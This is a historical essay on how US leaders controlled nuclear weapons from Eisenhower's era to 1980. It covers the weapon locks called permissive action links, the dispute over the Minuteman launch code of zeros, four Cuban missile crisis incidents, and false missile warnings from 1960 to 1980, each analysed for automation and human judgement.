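Ten days after John F. Kennedy took office, Bundy warned him that a subordinate who faced a substantial Russian attack and could not reach the president could "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy nevertheless left Eisenhower's instructions in force, including during the Berlin and Cuban crises. He concentrated instead on the weapons in Europe, some of which the United States had assigned to allied forces under American custody. The National Security Archive's *JFK Wondered Whether Control of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Assigned to NATO Allies* describes his doubts that these arrangements were legal. He and Bundy sent the allies no more weapons until there were plans to fit the weapons with locks.

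The lock was the permissive action link, or PAL, which prevents people who have a nuclear weapon from using it unless they can also unlock it. In the main version that Kennedy's advisers considered, an electromechanical device kept the weapon inoperable until the device received a preset number. Some bombs could not take this device at first, so they would get a combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, which the bomb needed to work. For short-range missiles and artillery shells, crews would keep the plug in a safe that could destroy its contents.

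In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, dated 6 June 1962, Kennedy ordered PALs for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether in American or allied hands. He chose the broadest of five options from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who expected the work to cost about $23 million and finish in August 1964. The plan left out Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon so small that the designers had no suitable lock for it.

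Wiesner listed four things a PAL might do: stop a deranged individual, satisfy the legal requirement for American control, prevent unauthorised use by troops in a crisis or battle, and make a stolen weapon useless. He thought the available devices would give good protection against a deranged individual and would deter unauthorised use by troops. They could not fully prevent the use of a stolen weapon, because a thief with enough time might bypass the lock. Full prevention would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tampered with it.

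He also acknowledged a weakness that better engineering could not remove, which was that any level of command could hold the number. If circumstances demanded it, the government could give the number to the American officer guarding the weapon, and control would then be as it had been before. A PAL therefore lets a government choose how senior the person in control must be, and enforce that choice on soldiers who already have the weapon. Before 1962, a president who wanted that kind of control had to keep the weapon away from the soldiers.

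The order did not cover the air defence weapons based in the United States, which officers had the broadest advance authority to use. It also did not cover the long-range nuclear forces. Missile submarines had no coded locks on their weapons during the Cold War, and a launch required several crew members to act together. The land-based Minuteman missiles did have a coded device, but the Air Force and one of its former officers disagree about whether it worked as a lock.

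### The Minuteman zeros

Before a Minuteman crew could launch its missiles, it had to enable them, a step that an officer quoted by Air Force Global Strike Command compares to cocking a pistol. The control panel had eight numbered wheels, with 100 million possible combinations. In 2004 Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman crew member, claimed in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* that the Strategic Air Command had set all eight wheels to zero and told the crews. According to Blair, the command worried more about delay in a real launch than about an unauthorised one.

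The House Armed Services Committee asked the military about this claim after it resurfaced in the press. The military replied that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) replied by citing Air Force manuals. The edition in force in June 1973 listed 00000000 as the normal setting of the code wheels, and the launch checklist had no step for entering any other number before a crew member turned the switch. In 1977, the Strategic Air Command replaced the panels, and crews then had to wait for an unlock code that came with the launch order. Under the March 1978 edition, crews had to enter an unlock code before turning the switch.

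The denial might be defensible if the Air Force regarded the zeros as a default setting and not as a code. But the Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977 supports Blair on the more important point, that crews had the code before the new panel was installed, whatever its digits were. It described the panel as a way to end each control centre's "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code from the centre. Until then, the two-person rule prevented one officer from launching alone, but two officers who conspired did not need a code from higher command.

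The change came about largely because the Air Force wanted to save money by employing fewer crew members, who would then have to go on duty more often. To give them some relief, it planned to let one of the two officers in a crew sleep during a shift. This weakened the two-person rule, so the Air Force needed a technical safeguard to compensate. Higher command thus gained real control over these missiles fifteen years after Kennedy's order.

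### Johnson's revisions and after

In March 1964 Johnson approved updated instructions, code-named Furtherance, which he understood to be basically the same as Eisenhower's. During that year's election campaign he denied that any such authority existed, and he did not correct himself when Bundy advised him to make a statement.

The substantial change came in October 1968, when Defense Secretary Clark Clifford and the other advisers recommended three revisions, according to the National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting* (1968). The old orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the United States was attacked and the president was dead or missing, regardless of which country was responsible. The first revision would let commanders strike one country alone and limit the response, in case the attack was small or accidental. The second would have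 them answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. The third only divided the orders into two documents. Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy, said of the old plan, "This was dangerous." Johnson approved the changes the next day.

Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, calls the old response nearly automatic, but a commander still had to order it. It was automatic in the sense that his instructions gave him no smaller option. The 1968 revision therefore gave the commander more to decide at the moment of attack, but reduced what he could do without the president in a conventional war.

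It did not reduce the number of people who might hold the authority. The new orders set out how a commander's "personal authority" would pass to someone else if he was unavailable, and they reminded commanders that the air defence permission of 1956 still applied. That permission lost its purpose when the last nuclear air defence weapon left service in 1986, because officers no longer had nuclear weapons that they could fire at approaching bombers without consulting anyone.

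It is less certain whether the other permission ended. Feaver and Geers report that in 1976 the government planned to revoke some or all of the arrangements dating from the 1950s. Blair's research, cited by the National Security Archive, indicates that predelegation continued at least into the late 1980s. In 1998 unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times that parts of it still existed (*Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*). The Pentagon's 2024 report to Congress on nuclear strategy reaffirmed the president's sole authority, as Knight-Boyle notes, but presidents had also claimed it throughout the years when their generals held secret permissions.

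The locks and the retirement of the air defence weapons are firmer evidence of recovered control than any policy statement, because they lasted for decades and changed what officers could physically do. Together they rule out an uninterrupted decline in nuclear control, at least when control is measured by rank. The time available followed a different course because it depended on Soviet missiles rather than American rules.

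| Measure | 1948 | About 1960 | Late 1980s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of automation | 2 | 2; 3 for air defence under SAGE | 2 |
| Who had authority | The president | The president; air defence officers against bombers; up to seven senior commanders in other emergencies | The president; possibly some senior commanders in an emergency |
| Who could physically use the weapons | Nobody in the armed forces until the civilian commission released them | Units that held them | Units with a code from higher command; submarine crews without one |
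| Time before an attack arrived | Hours, for a bomber | Hours for a bomber, about 30 minutes for a long-range missile | About 30 minutes for a long-range missile, 10–15 for one from a submarine |

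## The Cuban missile crisis: decisions taken by local commanders

The Cuban missile crisis was a confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union in October 1962 over nuclear missiles that the Soviet Union had secretly sent to Cuba. People rather than computers made nearly every decision, so the crisis is a good test of how firmly leaders controlled their forces when there was little automation. Neither President Kennedy nor the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted a war. Yet within two days Soviet generals gave an unauthorised order to shoot down an American plane, a submarine captain reportedly called for his nuclear torpedo, an American pilot strayed over the Soviet Union, and a radar crew reported a missile that did not exist.

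An American U-2, a spy plane that flew higher than fighters could reach, photographed the missiles on 14 October. Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba on 22 October. The State Department's *Telegram 6830 from the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Certain Military Commands* records that the Joint Chiefs had ordered a worldwide alert, DEFCON 3, to begin with his announcement. On 24 October the Strategic Air Command went to DEFCON 2, one step short of nuclear war. The worst of the crisis ended on 28 October, when Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly offered to remove American missiles from Turkey.

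### The shooting down of Major Anderson

Moscow kept tight control of the nuclear weapons in Cuba, at least on paper. The defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky (1962), sent orders to his commander in Cuba, General Issa Pliev, in telegrams titled *Telegram from TROSTNIK to PAVLOV*, after their code names. On 22 October Malinovsky told Pliev to prepare to repel an American landing, but without the nuclear forces. On 27 October he "categorically" confirmed that Pliev could not use nuclear weapons from missiles or aircraft without orders from Moscow.

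Pliev had more freedom with conventional anti-aircraft missiles. The historian Serhii Plokhy, writing in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a telegram of 26 October in which Pliev told Moscow that he would use all his anti-aircraft weapons if American aircraft struck Soviet sites. Khrushchev and Malinovsky approved. At about 8 a.m. the next day, with rain making an attack less likely, Pliev ordered his units to fire only if the enemy attacked them directly. The account of that order comes from the memory of Major Nikolai Serovoi, the duty officer at an air defence headquarters in central Cuba.

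About an hour later, Soviet radar picked up a U-2 flown by Major Rudolf Anderson. Regimental commanders pressed Serovoi for permission to shoot, and he telephoned Pliev's headquarters. Pliev was ill and had been up all night. He had gone to rest, and nobody could reach him. His deputy for air defence, General Stepan Grechko, discussed the plane with another deputy, General Leonid Garbuz. They feared its photographs would be in Washington within hours. According to the National Security Archive (2008), Soviet generals were especially worried about nuclear cruise missiles that had just moved to within 15 miles of the American naval base at Guantanamo.

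Grechko decided to fire. Garbuz remembered him saying, "I guess we'll both answer for it." The order passed down to a lieutenant, Aleksei Riapenko, who fired two missiles, bringing down the plane and killing Anderson.

Documents confirm part of this story. In his report to Khrushchev the next morning, Malinovsky (1962) gave the regiment, the number of missiles and the time, 1 hour and 20 minutes after the plane entered Cuban airspace. He wrote that the motive was to keep the photographs from the Americans. He did not say who gave the order, so the evidence for Grechko's part is officers' testimony from long afterwards.

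It is also unclear whether the generals broke an explicit order from Moscow. Plokhy says they did. But Garbuz recalled, in an account quoted by the National Security Archive, that Pliev had asked Malinovsky more than once for permission to shoot down spy planes and had received no answer. On 28 October Malinovsky told Pliev only that he had been "too hasty". This was a mild rebuke for open disobedience, but the incident had embarrassed Malinovsky, so he had reasons to play it down. In a telegram later that day, he forbade Pliev to send up fighters, "in addition to the order not to use S-75s", the missiles that had hit Anderson's plane. A ban therefore existed by that evening, but the telegram does not show when it began. On either account, Moscow had approved fire against an attack on its sites, not against a single reconnaissance plane.

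In Washington, Kennedy assumed that the Soviet leadership had chosen to escalate, and asked how "their decision" fitted the message Khrushchev had sent the night before. That evening his brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador that the military wanted to "respond to fire with fire", according to *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* (1962). The president held back and offered the exchange of missiles instead. Khrushchev's aide Oleg Troianovsky recalled that the Soviet leader was "seriously alarmed" to learn that a middle-rank officer had ordered the shot. Plokhy considers this alarm a key reason why Khrushchev settled.

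American information had also failed to reach Anderson. The crew of a reconnaissance plane near Cuba detected the radar that guided the Soviet missiles and reported it to Washington, but had no means of warning him.

### The submarine B-59

Four Soviet diesel submarines had sailed for Cuba on 1 October, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. The Americans hunting them did not know about the torpedoes. According to the National Security Archive (2012), the captains had oral instructions to use the torpedoes if an American attack holed the hull. Malinovsky's ban of 27 October listed the nuclear weapons under Pliev's command but did not mention the submarines.

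The US Navy planned to make submarines surface by dropping "four or five harmless explosive sound signals". The State Department sent this procedure to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, but the submarine commanders later said they never received it. Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis* quotes Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on B-59, comparing the experience to sitting in an iron barrel while someone beat it with a sledgehammer. John Peterson, an American officer in the hunt, acknowledged in 2002 that the charges might have sounded very different to the submarine crews.

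Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, was aboard B-59. In his 1997 talk, *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he described temperatures of 50°C inside the submarines, foul air, too little drinking water and sailors fainting at their posts. Contact with headquarters was unreliable, so the officers followed the crisis by listening to American public radio. They gathered that the situation was tense, but learned only after they got home how close war had been.

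B-59 surfaced on the evening of 27 October to charge its batteries. The deck logs of the destroyers *Beale* and *Cony* document the pursuit, the practice depth charges and the surfacing. The only evidence of what its captain, Valentin Savitsky, did next is testimony, most of which the National Security Archive (2022) has collected.

| Witness | Where he was | What he recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Arkhipov, in 1997 | On the conning tower | An aircraft's searchlights and gunfire blinded Savitsky, who could not give any orders |
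| Ryurik Ketov, in 2012 | Commanding another submarine | Savitsky ordered a dive and had the nuclear torpedo prepared; Arkhipov called him back |
| Orlov, from 1995 | Aboard, but not on the tower | Savitsky ordered the crew to assemble the nuclear torpedo |
| Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov, later | Aboard, but not on the tower | Savitsky ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo |

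In Ketov's version, Savitsky thought war had begun, but could not get down the narrow stairway because a signalling officer and his equipment were in the way. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and calmed Savitsky down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

In the popular version, told in The National Interest's *Did You Know?* (2020), Savitsky and the political officer agreed to fire, which would normally have been enough. But Arkhipov, who happened to be aboard, was also entitled to a say, and in some accounts he talked Savitsky out of it before the submarine surfaced. The words usually attributed to Savitsky, that war had perhaps already started "up above", also fit a submerged submarine. The accounts therefore disagree about where the argument took place and whether Savitsky was reacting to depth charges or to an aircraft. The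 Archive's description of the oral instructions mentions the captains but no vote among three officers, so the claim that Arkhipov had a veto needs better evidence.

Arkhipov never claimed to have stopped a launch. That is weak evidence that he did not, because he gave his talk partly to defend the navy against what he saw as a smear, and he used the word "nuclear" only when quoting a newspaper headline. The commanders' report of December 1962 mentions no incident on B-59, which the Archive takes as a sign that they wanted to keep it secret. Arkhipov did say that the captain might have dived by instinct and treated the gunfire as war. Written instructions allowed a captain to use conventional weapons against an "armed attack", but he had to judge whether shells landing beside the boat counted as one.

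Savitsky most likely panicked, called for the torpedo and let Arkhipov calm him. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*, Thomas Blanton, the Archive's director, went further in 2002, saying that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world". His claim assumes that the crew would otherwise have fired. Still, Savitsky could not reach Moscow, yet he had a nuclear weapon and permission to use it, and nobody in Washington knew this.

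### Captain Maultsby and the nuclear-armed fighters

The same day, another U-2 pilot, Captain Charles Maultsby, flew from Alaska towards the North Pole to collect radioactive dust from Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights hid the stars he was steering by, and his compass was useless so close to the Pole. At about noon Washington time, when he should have been landing in Alaska, he crossed into the Soviet Union. At least six Soviet fighters took off to shoot him down, but they could only climb to about 10,000 feet below him. The journalist Michael Dobbs (2008) reconstructed the flight from official charts, interviews and Maultsby's unpublished journals.

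Officers at the Strategic Air Command's headquarters in Nebraska followed the chase by intercepting Soviet air defence signals. They would not tell Maultsby exactly where he was, because that could have revealed that they were reading the signals. A navigator in Alaska could see dawn breaking and Maultsby could not, so the navigator concluded that the plane was far to the west. He then worked out a course home from the stars that Maultsby described.

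Defense Secretary Robert McNamara learned that the plane was missing at 1:41 p.m., more than an hour and a half after it entered Soviet airspace. He telephoned Kennedy four minutes later. By then Maultsby was gliding towards Alaska with his engine off. "There's always some son of a bitch who doesn't get the word," Kennedy said. McNamara then discovered that a second U-2 had taken off on the same route, and ordered it back.

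Air commanders had meanwhile sent two F-102 fighters to protect Maultsby from the Soviet aircraft. Because of the alert, technicians had replaced the fighters' conventional missiles with nuclear ones. Dobbs writes that in theory only the president could authorise their use, but Eisenhower's advance permission for air defence was still in force. Each pilot was alone in his cockpit and could fire by pressing a few buttons. One of the pilots, Lieutenant Leon Schmutz, was 26 and recently out of flight school. He wondered what he would do if he met a Soviet fighter, since his only weapon was nuclear. The F-102s found Maultsby and escorted him to an airstrip.

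Even around Florida, where the Joint Chiefs wanted only conventional air defence, they allowed an exception if a "pattern of actions elsewhere" indicated an attack (National Security Archive, 2010). A battle between fighters near Alaska could have looked like part of such a pattern. Khrushchev told Kennedy the next day that Soviet commanders could easily have taken Maultsby's plane for a nuclear bomber, "which might push us to a fateful step".

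Charts and Pentagon memoranda establish the route and the times, but the account of Schmutz's dilemma comes from later testimony, and people can embellish what they remember. In 1975, General David Burchinal recalled McNamara shouting that the president must get on the hotline to Moscow, but the two governments installed the hotline only after the crisis, as the National Security Archive points out.

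### The missile that was going to hit Tampa

American missile warning radars faced north, towards the Soviet Union, so the armed forces used a few other radars to cover Cuba, including one at Moorestown, New Jersey, that normally tracked satellites. On 26 October the Moorestown radar detected an American Titan II missile on a test flight from Florida. The radar crew nearly mistook it for an attack, according to JFKCountercoup's (2012) summary of research by the political scientist Scott Sagan, and the armed forces postponed further tests for the rest of the crisis.

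On 28 October the Moorestown operators warned NORAD, the North American air defence command, that a missile would hit Tampa, Florida, at 9:02 a.m. No explosion followed. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Attack on Tampa* reports that the operators had been running a tape that simulated an attack when a satellite appeared on their instruments. Akarinohon's *Falling Leaves (radar network)* attributes the warning to the tape alone and says a confusing satellite track appeared later that day, over Georgia. Both accounts are short and second-hand, so the exact cause is uncertain.

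A real missile would have left very little time to check. For a short flight on the most efficient path, ignoring air resistance and the time the engine burns, the flight time is

$$t \approx \sqrt{\frac{2d}{g}},$$

where *d* is the distance and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Tampa is about 540 km from Havana, which gives about five and a half minutes.

The radar crew had no weapons, but they could have misled someone who did. Eisenhower's instructions required senior commanders to know that a nuclear attack had really happened, so a predicted impact was not enough. Waiting until 9:02 showed whether an attack had happened, but it meant losing any chance to act before a real warhead landed.

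### Built-in accidents or successful restraint?

Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) compares two theories of accidents in dangerous technology. According to the optimistic theory, an organisation can run a hazardous system almost without accidents if its leaders put safety first, train people well and provide backups. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents will eventually happen in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and leave little time to intervene. Sagan found that the history of American nuclear weapons fitted Perrow's theory better. Extra safeguards can introduce new failures, and organisations that fear blame conceal the mistakes they most need to study.

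In October 1962, a test tape for a warning system produced a false warning. Because of an alert meant to deter war, the fighters sent to rescue Maultsby, a lost pilot, carried nuclear missiles. Nobody at the Strategic Air Command's headquarters had thought to suspend the flights to the Pole. His unit's official history describes his mission as "100 percent successful". The Soviet submarine commanders tried to suppress the story of B-59 for almost forty years.

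Others think there was little danger because the leaders were determined to avoid war. The American Scholar names the lawyer Theodore Voorhees as a recent defender of this view. Notes and transcripts of Kennedy's meetings lend it some support. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Annals of Blinksmanship*, Kennedy set out to avoid an invasion once the Joint Chiefs admitted that air strikes might miss some of the missiles. However, he put the odds of nuclear war at "between one out of three and even", as the Belfer Center's *Plokhy's New Cuban Missile Crisis Book Offers Glimpse Into the Minds* reports.

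The peaceful outcome does not decide between these views. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the four incidents had an independent 10% chance of leading to war. The chance of getting through all four would still have been

$$0.9^4 \approx 66\%.$$

Kennedy's restraint mattered greatly after Anderson's death, because he knew about the death and could choose how to respond. His restraint could not affect what happened aboard B-59, because he knew only that a submarine was there, and it came too late to guide the fighters over Alaska. Sagan is therefore more convincing about how the dangers arose, while restraint helps to explain why the one shooting that both leaders knew about did not escalate.

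Human judgement both created and averted danger during the crisis. Arkhipov is the usual example of human judgement as the last safeguard against nuclear war, but Savitsky's judgement created the danger that Arkhipov is credited with ending. Grechko and Garbuz were experienced officers who understood their orders and decided to go beyond them. A machine programmed to fire only at attacking aircraft would have spared Anderson, if it could tell a spy plane from a bomber. But if B-59's torpedo had been controlled by a machine programmed to answer gunfire, it might have been launched, since the machine could not have detected that the shells were meant to miss. Luck also helped, because a stairway was blocked and a plane flew too high for the Soviet fighters.

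Leaders tightened their control immediately. Malinovsky banned the use of missiles and fighters, and McNamara halted U-2 flights. Because these were emergency measures, they do not count as a lasting recovery of control. All four incidents fall at levels 1 and 2 of the five-level scale, near the end with the most human control. Leaders' control over their subordinates was weak, however, because the people who could use force were far below them in rank and sometimes out of contact.

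| Incident | Level of automation | Who could have started or widened the fighting | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson's U-2 | 2 | Two generals, without Pliev's or Moscow's approval | Over an hour in Cuban airspace; minutes once they expected it to leave |
| B-59 | 1 on the surface | The submarine's captain | Moments |
| Maultsby's U-2 | 2 | A lieutenant alone in an F-102; Soviet air defence officers | Over an hour for headquarters; moments if the fighters had met |
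| Moorestown | 2 | The president or a senior commander who believed the report | Minutes |

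## False missile warnings in the United States, 1960–1980

In October 1960, November 1979 and June 1980, American warning systems falsely reported Soviet missile attacks. Officers on duty rejected each report within minutes, and no president had to decide what to do. By 1980, however, machines did almost all the work of detecting and describing an attack, and the war plans included an option to retaliate before the first warhead landed. A president would have had a few minutes to decide whether the warning was real.

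### From the sensors to the president

After the alarms of June 1980, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Senators Hart and Goldwater to investigate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), described a chain of sensors, computers and command posts. Satellites detected the heat of a rocket engine, and radars detected the missile itself some minutes later. A natural event or faulty instrument that causes a false reading in a heat sensor is unlikely to cause one in a radar at the same time, so officers could check each against the other. Specialists call this dual phenomenology.

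Computers compared each heat signal with the known signatures of Soviet missiles. They also counted the missiles and projected the area where each might land, known as its threat fan. Most of the data went to NORAD's headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. The computers there passed the results to three other command posts: the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and a reserve centre in Maryland. The satellites and the main radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles also sent data directly to all four posts, so an officer at SAC could check NORAD's account against the sensor data.

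People judged whether the computer-generated picture meant an attack through a series of telephone conferences, each with more senior members than the last.

| Conference | Who took part | Purpose | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers at the four posts | To deal with events that were not threatening or ambiguous launches | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat | The same officers | To decide whether a detection threatened North America | 147 |
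| Threat assessment | Also senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs | To assess the threat and start protecting the forces | 4 |
| Missile attack | Also the president | To decide how to respond | 0 |

The routine conferences had causes such as natural heat sources or a change in a sensor's position, and they should not be counted as near-wars. Somebody had to evaluate each of the 147 possible threats, about one every four days, but only four led to a threat assessment conference. One was called in October 1979, when a radar in Oregon misidentified a falling rocket body as a missile, and another in March 1980, when the Soviet Union launched submarine missiles in training. NORAD's own computers caused the other two.

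The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, counted a fifth conference, on 6 June 1980, in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). But a White House memorandum from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that officers kept the alarm below the level of such a conference, which supports the senators' count of four.

In March 1980, SAC began to react to a missile launch before any senior officer had discussed it. William Odom, the military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, listened to the conference call about the launch. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that SAC changed its readiness at 9:30 p.m. because one missile's threat fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The conference began at 9:32, as the president's airborne command post started to roll. Five minutes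 later, officers established that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East, and ended the call.

### The Moon over Norway, 1960

In 1960 the United States had no working warning satellites and relied mainly on the new radar at Thule in Greenland. It was the first of three planned stations that would detect missiles coming over the Arctic at least 15 minutes before impact, according to the Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*.

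On 5 October 1960, NORAD received signals from Thule indicating with 99.9% certainty that a massive Soviet attack was under way (Wright 2015, *The Moon and Nuclear War*). Time, describing a television re-creation of the event, reported more than a hundred objects on the screens. According to the magazine's earlier account, *Reaching for the Moon*, bombers waited on the runways for orders while somebody telephoned an engineer named Holmes at home in New Jersey.

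The radar had detected the Moon rising over Norway. An echo from a missile 4,000 km away returns in less than three hundredths of a second, while one from the Moon, about 384,000 km away, takes around 2.6 seconds. By then a radar has sent out many more pulses. If its computer times the echo from the most recent pulse, it calculates a distance that is far too short. This error probably made the Moon appear as many nearby objects.

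The computers found no launch point for the objects and predicted no point of impact, and the NORAD commander concluded that they were not missiles. According to a popular account, Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, an officer named Slemon instead asked where Khrushchev was and called off the alert when he learned that he was at the United Nations in New York. The story needs better evidence, but it illustrates a limit of the 99.9% figure, which was based on how well the radar echoes matched an expected attack and took no account of whether the Soviet Union had any reason to attack that day.

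### Exercise data on the live screens, 1979

On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive. This false alarm was much more convincing than the earlier one caused by the Moon. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) explains that the display had the pattern of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. It also appeared at several command posts, which made a local fault seem unlikely.

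The false warning occurred when NORAD was testing software on the same computers that handled live warnings, and simulated attack data passed into the real displays. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) shows that the cause was less certain. NORAD could not reproduce the fault, and four months later its commander, General James Hartinger, still did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

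NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president or the defense secretary. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, missile crews went to their highest alert, and after six minutes satellite data had not confirmed the attack. NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that they had seen a "very high probability" of a false alarm almost from the start. According to the headline of a later Archive posting, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack *was* under way, but this conflicts with the officers' account, and the headline is probably missing a "no".

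In 1960 the officers noticed that the supposed attack made no sense. Officers could not have recognised the 1979 warning as false in this way, because it came from an exercise written to resemble a plausible Soviet attack. Only the sensor data could reveal the error, and it did because the fault was in the computers and did not affect the satellites or radars.

The best-known story about this alarm comes from Robert Gates, who worked on the National Security Council staff and later became defense secretary. He heard it from Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser. In this account, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. But notes that Odom made at the time, since declassified, raise doubts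 about whether the call happened as described, and Brzezinski may have combined two alarms in his memory.

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". American officials drafted a reply that dismissed his message as inaccurate. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, privately thought Brezhnev had a point. He wrote that such alarms were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

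### A failed chip, 1980

NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the numbers of missiles. In June 1980 a 46-cent chip failed in the equipment that assembled the messages and randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos, so 000 could become 002 or 200.

Hart and Goldwater reconstructed what happened on 3 June. At about 2:26 a.m., SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, then more 18 seconds later. SAC's officers telephoned NORAD, where staff saw no missiles. SAC's duty controller ordered the bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The display then cleared, and the crews shut the engines down but stayed on board. SAC's display later showed intercontinental missiles, and after that the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched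 missiles.

The Pentagon's duty officer called a missile display conference. All four posts soon agreed that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow any pattern expected of a real attack, and the posts' displays showed different attacks. The officer then called a threat assessment conference, mainly to make sure that everybody knew there was no threat. As an unintended result, the Pacific Command automatically prepared its own airborne command post. The aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack, and it stayed up for several hours.

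NORAD then ran its computers in the same arrangement to find the fault. At 3:38 p.m. on 6 June the false warnings came back, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Officers identified the error within minutes. They kept the president's airborne command post on the ground and switched NORAD to its backup computer. In July, Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote to Carter that engineers had been unable to make the suspected chip fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

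### Launch under attack and the president's few minutes

During the late 1970s, launch under attack became an established option in American war plans. This option made false warnings more dangerous, because a government that fires before any warhead lands must trust its sensors.

An intercontinental missile takes half an hour to arrive, but the president would have only part of that time to decide. Officers would have to assess the warning and reach him, then send his order in time for American missiles to leave their silos. According to Gates, Brzezinski knew that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Missiles launched from submarines could arrive before these steps were complete. Hart and Goldwater expected submarine missiles to destroy many of the ground radars and command posts, which made the first few minutes of warning especially valuable.

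Bruce Blair, the former missile officer who criticised the Minuteman launch codes, argued that this schedule weakened safeguards. Earlier procedures had called for confirmation that a Soviet attack was under way or had already occurred. Once the plan was to launch first, every check reduced the time left to launch the missiles. By the time a president joined the call, senior officers would already have told one another that the attack was real. He could still refuse, but the whole procedure would push him to approve.

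The physicist Richard Garwin similarly wrote that the system reduces the decision-maker's role "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors". *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) quotes him and the strategist Fred Iklé, who said that anybody who promised a totally safe system for launching on warning was a fool. On the five-level scale, a president who approves a prepared option is at level 3. If Blair is right, level 3 could in this case work much like level 4, with the president having a few minutes to stop a process that is already under way.

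### How far the record reassures

Hart and Goldwater rejected the idea that the United States had come close to nuclear war in June 1980. They wrote that the electronics had failed but "the human part correctly evaluated it". Starting the bombers' engines was a sensible precaution because it let the aircraft escape without sending them to attack. A nuclear strike would have required many further steps, all under senior control. Brown likewise told Carter that "human safeguards" left no chance of an irreversible mistake, though he warned that another fault might someday cause a false alert.

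The record partly supports them. In 1979 and 1980, independent sensors showed that the warnings were false, and duty officers trusted those sensors over displays that showed an attack. But the alarms tested only duty officers, who could reject a warning without having to decide on nuclear war. No false alarm lasted long enough to put a president in the position that worried Blair.

Scott Sagan, whose study of nuclear accidents also covers the Cuban crisis, argued that officials learned too little because they blamed a cheap chip or a careless operator. He asked what would have happened if the same fault had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. The senators' figures allow a rough estimate for calm times. NORAD kept no record of computer errors before June 1980, but its spokesmen thought that false data might appear two or three times a year. In 1979 there were 78 detections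 of possible threats. If errors and detections are unrelated, the expected number of times a year that one falls within ten minutes of the other, assuming three errors, is

$$3 \times 78 \times \frac{20}{525{,}600} \approx 0.009,$$

where 525,600 is the number of minutes in a year. That is about once a century. Most such coincidences would be harmless, because the computer error and the real launch would have to look like parts of the same attack. A crisis changes the calculation, since both sides might move more forces and test more weapons, and officers would be readier to believe the worst. Journalists asked in 1980 whether Soviet officers might also see American bombers preparing and react in turn. An American official could only say that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good.

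Hart and Goldwater also worried that officers might miss a real attack. They found "an air of confusion" after the officers had identified the data as false on 3 June, and wondered whether the same people could have recognised a real attack that arrived among stray signals. The always/never dilemma applies to warning too, because an officer who has learned to distrust the machine is less likely to act on a false alarm but also less likely to recognise a real attack.

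### What changed after the alarms

NORAD's officers had known before November 1979 that testing on live computers was risky. They had asked for a separate machine, but were told there was no money. After the alarm, the government paid $16 million for a test centre outside the mountain. NORAD also stopped sending line checks that looked like attack warnings, added software to detect errors in outgoing messages, and installed a screen that showed what it was sending to the other posts. Until then, its officers could not see the messages that were causing alarm at those posts.

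Two changes restored human judgement to steps previously governed by a rule or handled by a computer. SAC's duty officer had been instructed to alert the bomber force at any indication of an attack. Now, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's warning with direct reports from the sensors. According to GAO, NORAD's commander also now had to release every outgoing warning message. The senators called the SAC change interim, however, so it is weak evidence of a lasting recovery of control.

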